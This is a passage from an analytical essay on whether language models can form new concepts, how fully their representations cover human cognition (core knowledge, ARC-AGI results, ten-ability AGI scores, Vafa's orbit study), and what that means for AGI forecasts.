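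Ord's account still leaves Fodor's puzzle unsolved. He treats all three kinds of generalization as Bayesian inference, so a learner can infer the cone only if cones were already among the hypotheses it could consider.

### Imitation and continual learning

Steven Byrnes argues that language models cannot build up new concepts once their weights stop changing. In the discussion of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can read while answering. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

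The argument depends on how concepts build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. As a person spends weeks on the early chapters of a textbook, their brain changes, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights stay the same. For each token it produces, it has only as many sequential steps as it has layers, and in those steps it must make sense of the textbook from the beginning. According to Byrnes, notes don't help, because on the next pass they are just more pages the model can't understand.

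Byrnes makes the same point about learning by imitation. Suppose a model watches another program learn a video game over a million steps of trial and error. The model may learn to play as well as its teacher did at the end. But Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving as the teacher would, because it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the teacher's weights while its own weights stay fixed.

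One reader objected that a model can write down its conclusions in a form that its early layers can quickly take in, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write such notes well. The theorem about chain of thought supports this objection in principle, since a model that writes enough steps can do any practical computation, including simulating learning. Byrnes accepts this but considers it unrealistic. The two disagree about what training will find, which the theorem doesn't settle. Another reader reported a small network that had learned to imitate a learning method for choosing among slot machines. It kept learning until step 100, although its training had stopped at step 50. This is an example of what Byrnes doubts, but choosing among slot machines doesn't require concepts that build on one another.

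The argument also applies only while the weights are frozen. Byrnes fully expects someone to eventually invent a system that learns continually by changing its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes also claims that a closed group of language models could not invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but offers much less argument for this.

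### How training forms new features

A network forms representations that nobody gave it while its weights are changing. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network had to answer questions such as who someone's aunt was. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. All the information about a person had to pass through six hidden units. After training, one of these units distinguished the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and another coded the branch of the family.

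Gradient descent, the method behind this, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose one hidden unit is slightly more active for older people. This slightly improves the network's answers to questions about parents, so training strengthens the tendency, and after many rounds the unit represents a person's generation. The network that learned to add on a clock face developed its circular representation in the same way.

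This demonstration is a good answer to the claim that networks can only rearrange the features in their input. Fodor could repeat that the network's wiring made the "generation" unit possible from the start, but as with the number program, the search still had to find it. The demonstration also limits the reductive claim, because the search is done by gradient descent, which changes weights in response to errors and doesn't fill in a missing part. If the search supplies the representations, pattern completion explains how the network answers a question, but the concepts it uses to do so come from gradient descent.

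Reinforcement learning goes further, because it doesn't need examples of the right behaviour. Demski describes three kinds of training, each with a higher limit than the last. A model that only predicts human text can at best match what people write. Training on human judgements can improve a model only as long as people can tell better answers from worse ones. When a program checks the answers, training can find and reinforce lines of reasoning that no person has written down or would have recognized as promising.

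This last method is limited to results that can be checked. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a new definition is worth having. Byrnes notes that people did mathematics for centuries without such programs, so they must have had some other way to judge their ideas. Models could therefore become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming equally good at deciding what to define.

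### Wyeth's challenge

In February 2025, Wyeth argued in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", although they had memorized more than any person could. Wyeth took this as a sign that they lacked some kind of thinking altogether. When a reader asked about a model being the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, Wyeth answered that a correct and reasonably interesting paper "would completely change my mind".

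Demski passed the challenge on to other readers. One suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs and an evolutionary search kept the best. A few of these programs produced a new result, a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Another reader called this a poor example because the model was one component of a larger system designed for the purpose. Wyeth explained that proving any open conjecture would count if nobody had made up the conjecture for the occasion, and added that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production".

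Models have now clearly met the first of these two standards. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) concluded that language models had made novel discoveries in many fields and that mathematical discovery had sped up somewhat. Much larger results followed within weeks. Whether models have met the second standard depends on what is in the proofs.

### Blowup in fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof, and it has passed a formal check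 in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

The same week, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a closely related result, a proof of blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. They found the proof with a great deal of help from AI. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, notes that they built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In a separate post, Tao (2026) gives the clearest account of the ideas in this area. The strategy starts with a flow and adds a small, localized ripple at a much finer scale. The large flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the large flow. Just before blowup, the ripple takes over, and a still finer ripple can grow on top of it. Earlier versions of the method needed a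 rough outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster made it work with a smooth one.

This was a major advance, but people had already published its central idea. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu removed the outside force from the Euler result, again with heavy AI assistance. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks several new results by how well "digested" they are and lists that proof first.

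OpenAI's own proof is harder to assess in this respect. Two weeks after its release, mathematicians were not learning much from it, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026). The proof may contain no new idea, or it may contain one that nobody has yet extracted. Tao (2026) had worried about this shortly before the announcement, arguing that the problem has little direct use in physics and that an answer generated mainly by AI could spoil it as a source of further advances. A correct proof can settle a famous problem without supplying the new concepts that may be much of what mathematicians want from it.

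### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere can be turned into the standard one smoothly, without creases. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers that disprove it. They construct "exotic" spheres, which can be deformed into the standard sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, and according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers describe infinitely many.

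Topologists show that two spaces differ by using an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that can be smoothly turned into each other. One of OpenAI's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined several years earlier. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that these modules fill a four-dimensional space with surfaces that end in knotted loops on the edges of small balls. Each ball carries a label from Khovanov homology, an existing invariant of knots and links. Morrison writes that the proof follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop.

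The proof did add things of its own. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), the proof builds surfaces from pairs of parallel tori (doughnut shapes) facing in opposite directions. It then shows that these surfaces are independent of one another in the lasagna module, which distinguishes the new spheres from the standard one. The second proof, checked in Lean, reaches the same conclusion by counting monopoles, solutions to certain equations from physics. Topologists already used these counts as invariants.

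In both proofs, the AI found new objects and arguments, but it identified them using concepts that people had developed. This is more than filling in a familiar template, since experts had the lasagna modules for years without finding an exotic sphere. It is still closer to Demski's deductive closure than to inventing the lasagna module.

We should be careful about holding this against the models, because most human mathematics also uses inherited concepts. Grigori Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed Richard Hamilton's programme. Perelman also introduced new quantities, including a form of entropy, that other mathematicians have used since. The OpenAI proofs may contain something similar that specialists haven't noticed yet. For now, they refute Wyeth's claim that models produce nothing new, but they don't show that models create concepts as people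 sometimes do.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and Go. The comparison fits proving fixed statements better than it fits the rest of mathematics. Mathematicians regularly change the objects they study, as they did when they introduced negative numbers or the matrix, while a chess program works with pieces that are already given.

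### What would show a system creating representations

Byrnes's thought experiment gives the model textbooks, so it tests whether the model can take in other people's concepts. It could be adapted into a real test of whether a model can create its own. Researchers would remove linear algebra and everything derived from it from the training data, withhold the textbooks, and give the model problems that are awkward to solve without matrices, such as tracking several quantities that all influence one another. Reinventing the matrix would count as creation by Benson-Tilsen's standard, so researchers could test for a concept they already know well and would recognize.

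A system might solve the problems by long calculation with old concepts, so the researchers would also need to find an internal state or a written definition that functions as a matrix, and show that altering it changes the answers. The system should also use the same representation on a different kind of problem, such as rotating a shape after working with prices. Otherwise the representation could be like the parity code for exclusive-or, which only restates one answer. Finally, the system should still have the concept after its notes are gone, and build further concepts on it.

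The family-tree and clock networks already pass part of this test. Both formed useful codes that were absent from their inputs, and researchers worked out in detail how the clock network used its code. But each network formed its code for a single narrow task, through long training on examples that people had chosen. The mathematical proofs have enormous range, but so far they have produced no concept that mathematicians have recognized as new and adopted for other problems. If mathematicians began to teach a model's definition because it made old problems easier, that would be the strongest evidence outside a laboratory.

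The matrix test would also show where new representations come from. If a model with frozen weights passed by writing notes to itself, Byrnes would be wrong, and repeated pattern completion could produce new concepts as well as apply old ones. If only systems that kept changing their weights passed, the reductive claim would need a theory of learning, and pattern completion would describe only what happens after learning.

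## How much of cognition current models' representations cover

A system can have good representations for one part of the world and none for another. Representational coverage is the range of domains and basic concepts for which a system has representations good enough to reason with. It is looser than k-coverage, which concerns the inputs a learner can reach within a single task. The reductive claim can be true even if a model's coverage is narrow, because it only describes what happens once the right representations are in place. The optimist's claim that models differ from people only in degree also requires that models can represent roughly what people can.

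A model's representations can cover too little in three ways, and a model that answers questions about cooking might have all three problems. It might lack a whole domain, such as touch, which bakers partly rely on to judge dough. It might lack a basic concept that many domains share, such as the idea that butter still exists after someone shuts the fridge door. Or it might predict well from a representation with the wrong structure. A model that has memorized the roasting time for a chicken of every usual weight will be right about chickens but wrong about a flat piece of meat of the same weight, because it doesn't represent heat moving inwards from the surface.

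Developers can often add a missing domain by collecting data from it. A missing concept is more serious, since it would cause errors in every domain that depends on it. The wrong structure may cause no errors until the situation changes, so it may not show up in ordinary test scores.

### Core knowledge

The best-known list of basic concepts comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants begin life with a few specialized systems that she calls core knowledge. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes these systems as foundations for more complex reasoning and learning, and notes that the theory has grown to include six. They deal with objects, places, number, shapes, agents that pursue goals, and other people as social partners.

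In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box behind the screen. In some trials the screen stopped where the hidden box should have blocked it, and in others it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. They seem to have expected the box to still be there.

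In 1994, Linda Hermer and Spelke tested toddlers' sense of space. They hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room while a toddler watched, then turned the child around until the child was disoriented. Toddlers searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally often. The two corners have the same shape, with the longer wall on the same side, but one wall of the room was blue, and the toddlers didn't use it to tell the corners apart. Later experiments found that toddlers do use the coloured wall in a larger room, so the system for shape is not as isolated from other information as it first appeared.

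Applied to AI, core knowledge leads to an argument that more data of the usual kind won't be enough:

1. People build the rest of their knowledge on a few concepts that they have from infancy.
2. Writers take these concepts for granted, so text rarely spells them out. No recipe mentions that the butter continues to exist inside the fridge.
3. A model trained on text therefore lacks the concepts, or has a patchy substitute assembled from their effects on what people write.
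4. Whatever the model builds on that substitute will fail in situations where text offers little guidance.

A February 2026 essay relied on an argument of this kind to conclude that AGI is not imminent. The third step is the doubtful one. A text may never state that hidden objects persist, but in many stories someone puts a thing away and finds it later, and a model that represents persistence will predict those stories better. The family-tree network learned to represent generations without being told that they exist. Developers also train many current models on images and video. Core knowledge may be how evolution spares infants a great deal of learning, so a learner with far more data may or may not need it.

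### From puzzles on a grid to games without instructions

In 2019, François Chollet turned core knowledge into a test for machines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to colour in the inside of every closed loop. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles need only core knowledge, which people typically have before the age of four. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

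Machines did much worse on it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. That year's competition winner solved 24% of them.

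By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on the harder ones. These scores are less informative than they look. ARC Prize suspects that leading models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers used in ARC files, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until the training data covers almost everything the test could contain. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A network that small can't contain much knowledge about the world, so a system that specialises in grid puzzles must be able to solve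 a fair part of the test.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The designers allowed themselves to use objects, geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents with goals. They excluded letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". The original puzzles also drew on number, which is not on the list for the games.

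They also tried to keep the games different from one another. Two games count as too similar if a single program that solves both could be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Automatic players pressing random keys for a million steps must also be unable to get past the later levels.

The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people need. A program that tries everything loses points, but a model can reason at great length between moves without penalty. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game, but not how much computation it needs.

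### The newest ARC scores

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores at release of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. The 100% means that people could solve every game, not that each person solved them all. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported 0.43% for one model and 0.18% for the other. The argument from missing basic concepts looked strong at that point, since the games required little else.

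It looks much weaker now. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later, and in September GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, came close to a perfect score in one of two test setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session. The scores below come from ARC Prize and Faisal:

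| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure for GPT-6 Astra as the one the benchmark supports. That is reasonable for comparing companies' models, because the standard setup is the same for all of them. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

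The gap between the setups also changes how to interpret the earlier failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six. The model evidently had the concepts the game required but had been losing its earlier reasoning. But tripling a score of a few per cent still leaves most of the benchmark unsolved, so lost reasoning explains only part of the failures.

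The ARC Prize Foundation had expected even a successful AI to need many more actions than a person. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, acknowledges that this was wrong. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public and is, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

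Astra's notes suggest how. It wrote down where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take in what order, all in its own shorthand. One note recorded the turn and the player's position, and that the player faced west and carried nothing. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Astra, a network trained to complete patterns, made an explicit, symbolic model and reasoned with it, much as Rumelhart and colleagues described people doing with pencil and paper.

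A system that lacked a usable notion of an object or an agent could hardly do this, but the result is still limited as evidence about core knowledge. On a grid, an object is a block of coloured cells with sharp edges, whereas an infant has to pick out a box from a changing pattern of light. The games are also deterministic, and each has a definite goal to discover. Developers also had about five months after the release to train models on similar games. If training had made such games routine, that would explain why Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but a very good player might also score that high.

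*ARC-AGI-3*, written before these results, claims that a model's reasoning is tied to how well its training covers a domain, and that human reasoning is not. The claim about humans is too strong, because familiarity matters to people as well. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people reason better about what is north of Chicago than about what is north of a painting. It is more plausible that human reasoning depends less on familiarity than models' reasoning does. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, declined to call Astra AGI, citing a lack of evidence. The foundation plans the next test in the series, on the creation of new ideas, for early 2027.

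### A profile of ten abilities

The ARC tests examine a few concepts in depth. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went for breadth. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. To measure it, they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups, and gave each of ten groups a tenth of the total score:

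| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

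GPT-5's scores for individual abilities are more informative than its total of 57%. It had full marks for mathematics and none for storing what it learned, a combination that hardly exists among people. Newer models would probably score higher, at least for reasoning, but the proposal's website still lists GPT-5's total as its latest result.

Other researchers have objected mainly to adding up the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for long-term storage. Its speed adds nine points towards AGI, even though it can't retain anything it learns from one session to the next. Reynolds adds that many models make up for this with a very long context window or by looking things up in an outside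 store.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentage scores and takes the tenth root, would avoid the problem because a single zero brings the whole result to zero. GPT-5 would therefore score 0%. But if its storage score rose from 0% to 1%, its overall score would jump to 39%, although the model would have hardly changed. Any single number depends on a decision about which gaps are fatal, which the ten scores alone don't settle.

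*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' list also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in a standard version of the theory. They wanted to measure digital intelligence, so a model could score 100% without abilities such as touch and control of movement.

A less obvious omission is the basic concepts. Psychologists identified these groups of abilities by giving many people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. This method picks out abilities in which people differ. Practically every adult knows that a box continues to exist behind a screen, so this knowledge has no place of its own in the theory. A test battery for people can assume core knowledge, but a machine may lack it.

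### Bodies and long projects

Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on a Gemini model, in November 2025. It plays three-dimensional video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. On a set of complex tasks, people completed 71%, the first SIMA completed 31%, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled that. Google DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 still struggled with long tasks, precise control and complicated scenes, and remembered only a short stretch of what it had done. Even an agent that played perfectly this way would have learned nothing about weight or friction from handling things, because the key press is the same whether the character lifts a feather or a log.

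ENACT, published the same month, tests whether models that process images and text understand how actions change what a person sees. Its nearly 9,000 questions show simulated household activities from the point of view of whoever is carrying them out. In half of the test, the model gets a list of actions and has to put shuffled pictures in order. In the other half, it gets the pictures in order and has to order the actions. Models did worse than people, and the gap widened as the sequences became longer. Models did worse at ordering pictures than at ordering actions, perhaps because ordering pictures requires imagining a scene, while ordering actions mostly requires spotting what changed between two scenes. They also did better with right-handed actions and when the camera was placed like human eyes, which suggests that their representations were shaped by the kinds of pictures people usually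 take.

Both results come from models that are now a year old, and neither test measures physical skill directly. They still support the modest conclusion that a model could lack the domain of bodily action but have the concept of an object, as someone can know what a bicycle is without being able to ride one.

Long projects are another missing domain, although all the work in them can be done on a computer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

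In the research tasks that Epoch AI describes, the models fell back on existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These weaknesses look like failures of judgement about what to do next rather than gaps in knowledge, and Chang would attribute them to a missing control layer. A supporter of the reductive claim could say that the models lack representations of what makes a finding important, because the finished reports they learn from seldom show what the researchers discarded. The test can't show which explanation is right. It also sets a high bar, since an employer chooses its staff for these tasks and most well-educated adults would fail them too.

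### Good predictions from the wrong structure

A model may have the right domain and make excellent predictions, yet represent the domain in a way that breaks down elsewhere. Planetary motion is a good place to look for this. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves ten degrees between two observations. A predictor that always adds another ten degrees will be right every time, without representing gravity. Ask it how hard the star pulls on the planet, and it has nothing to work with. Newton's law gives the answer as

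F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same formula also covers tides, comets and falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. To find out what it had learned, they then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn Newton's law. They used a program that searches for a short formula to summarize the model's answers. The formulas it found had nested sines and cosines instead of the inverse square, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

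The task was hard in one respect, because the force depends on the planet's mass and an orbit contains very little information about that mass. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets almost equally. This missing information could explain some of the model's errors, but not its failure to find a stable dependence on distance, which is clear from any orbit. The model had apparently learned different methods that each worked for some solar systems.

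In 2024 the same group had reported a similar result for a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, which gave valid directions almost every time. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, the map included streets that couldn't exist, such as some that passed over others. Closing 1% of the streets reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, whereas a driver with an accurate map could have taken detours.

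*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are the same. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred variations of the networks behind them. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, whereas changing one in the trained network smeared or bent the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any particular feature.

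Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, for example by drawing the left and right sides of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled if features that should be independent change together. Both kinds of representation produce exactly the same pixels, so no test of the picture could tell them apart, but the difference would matter if someone wanted the network to draw a skull with its mouth shut.

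How far this extends to large models is unknown. Representing the mouth as something that moves wouldn't help a network draw one skull, but it would help a network trained on thousands of faces. Gradient descent also doesn't always lead to fracture, since the network that learned clock arithmetic this way represented every number on one circle. The orbit study is harder to dismiss as a result of narrow training data, because its model learned from a huge variety of orbits.

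### Whether models converge on the same representations

Some evidence points the other way. If separately trained models end up with similar representations, a natural explanation is that those representations are all getting closer to the structure of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes this explanation. Its name comes from Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality.

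Huh and colleagues' main comparison is between how a vision model encodes pictures and how a language model encodes their captions. For each picture, they list the ten others closest to it in the vision model's code, do the same for its caption in the language model's code, and count how many items the two lists share. With 1,000 pictures, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1%. They found a larger overlap, and it grew as the language models became better, although those models had learned from text. But it reached only about 16%, and they acknowledged that they could not tell whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

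*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that part of the trend comes from how similarity is measured. Common measures tend to give higher values for larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common, so a rise with size doesn't by itself show convergence. The paper corrects for this by scrambling which item goes with which and subtracting the similarity that remains. After the correction, the convergence in the overall layout of the representations mostly disappears, but the similarity in which items are neighbours remains. Two models may both place "cat" next to "dog" but differ in how far apart they place them and where they place animals in relation to everything else.

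That finding suggests that text conveys some of what pictures do, which counts against the idea that a model trained only on text represents nothing about the visible world. But it doesn't rebut the orbit study, because two predictors that both add ten degrees would agree perfectly without either representing gravity. Models that learn from similar data by similar methods could also converge on the same shortcuts.

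### Whether current models are already general enough

Chen and colleagues conclude in a Nature commentary that current models already have general intelligence, and they consider these gaps among the objections. Their definition, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where clear cases such as people set the standard for "sufficient". On this definition, a system can have large gaps and still qualify, as people do.

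Chen and colleagues answer the objection about bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated for decades through text and a synthetic voice, and whose intelligence nobody doubted. Hawking fell ill at about 21, after growing up moving about and handling things. His case shows that someone who loses most control of their body can keep and use the representations it helped to form, but it provides little evidence about a system that never had a body.

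Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models lack a world model by arguing that models can say what would happen if things were different. A model can predict, for example, that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will probably shatter and that a pillow will not. This is weak evidence, because the answer could come from a representation of hardness and force or from the many texts in which glasses break. Vafa's orbit model also made correct predictions, and its weakness appeared only when the researchers tested it on something other than the next position. A model that handled objects and materials it had never read about would be better evidence, so GPT-6 Astra's record in unfamiliar games supports Chen and colleagues' reply better than their own example does.

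The reply in Tech Policy Press instead describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, including an impulse to produce doubt and resolve it. It argues that it is not useful to infer intelligence from a list of abilities. Under this definition, a model with no gaps in its coverage of cognition might still lack intelligence. Measuring coverage cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what intelligence means.

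If breadth is the standard, the best-documented gaps are in the domains that language models cover. The models learn little or nothing from touch and movement, their weights stay fixed while they work, and they do not yet complete professional projects to an employer's standard, even when the whole job consists of reading, calculating and writing. The claim that they lack the concepts of object, space or agent has lost most of its support since July 2026, at least for grid-based worlds. The available tests of whether they have those concepts in settings such as a cluttered kitchen are out of date.

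Whether models represent structure is the least settled question. The clearest failures come from networks that researchers trained from scratch on one narrow kind of data, whereas a large model trained on physics textbooks can write down Newton's law. But it might still predict how a cup falls by some other means, much as people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes call 798 odd. To find out, researchers would have to adapt the test that Vafa and colleagues ran on orbits to everyday scenes. They would teach a large model a new quantity that depends on the true state of the scene and check whether it generalizes in line with the physics.

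## What narrow coverage shows about when AGI will arrive

Narrow coverage is a problem for the optimist's argument that people and language models both complete patterns, so they differ only in degree, and greater scale will remove the difference. But it doesn't show that AGI is far off. Some forecasters think that models still lack basic abilities but expect AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

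### The optimist's argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that all thinking is pattern completion over suitable representations. The argument needs pattern completion to explain thinking fully, but the evidence supports only weaker claims. The premise is empty if any regularity counts as a pattern, and false if "pattern matching" has Chang and colleagues' strict sense. A version in between may be true, but its supporters haven't yet worked it out in enough detail to test.

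The second premise, that language models complete patterns over learned representations, comes close to describing how they work. But the first premise was about *suitable* representations, and the ones a model has learned may not be suitable. For example, a model that has never lifted anything may lack a good representation of weight, and without one it has no basis for predicting how a full bucket will swing. Someone can therefore accept both premises and still reject the inference that models differ from people only in degree.

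One could call this a difference of degree too, as someone who knows ten words of French differs in degree from a native speaker. But that makes it harder to defend the next premise, that greater scale will remove the difference, because more text may not supply what text leaves out. In Chang and colleagues' two-hop task, larger networks also needed about as much data as small ones. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, counts chains of thought and training on human feedback among the landmark discoveries behind today's models, and neither is simply a matter of size.

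However, sceptics began to dismiss scale before it had been fully tested. In February 2025, one of Wyeth's readers estimated that a $150 billion training system in 2028 could use about 2,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training did. At that point, nobody had trained a model with even 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. A defender could also stretch "scale" to include new training methods, longer reasoning and better tools. That makes the premise more plausible, but turns it into a forecast that researchers will keep finding improvements, which the nature of thought gives no reason to expect.

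The argument therefore fails to show that only scale separates today's models from AGI. Even if it succeeded, we would not know how much scale AGI requires or how long developers would need to reach it. The reductive claim does remove one reason for ruling out AGI, the objection that a system that matches patterns can never think, however large it grows.

### How far the reductive claim should move a forecast

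Bayes' rule can measure this. The odds someone should give a forecast after learning something new are their earlier odds, multiplied by the probability of the new information if the forecast is right and divided by its probability if the forecast is wrong.

Suppose someone gives even odds on AGI arriving early, say within ten years, and then learns that the reductive claim is true. Suppose also that the claim had a probability of 0.6 if AGI comes early and 0.5 if it comes late. These numbers are only an illustration. The new probability of early arrival is

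(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55.

The forecast moves from 50% to 55%. A refutation of the claim would do about as little, lowering it to 44%.

The two probabilities should be close because the claim fits a late arrival nearly as well as an early one. All thinking could be pattern completion, and engineers could still need fifty years to give machines the representations that people get from evolution and childhood. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the forecast would rise to 75%. But a person who picks those numbers must already believe that the right representations come quickly once thinking is known to be pattern completion. That belief would account for most of the rise, and it needs separate evidence.

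### How far a gap in coverage should move it

Narrow coverage alone doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because the date also depends on how fast the gap closes. Suppose that models lack 40% of human coverage and that AGI arrives when the gap is down to 5%. The gap must then halve three times, which takes three years if it halves every year and fifteen if it halves every five years.

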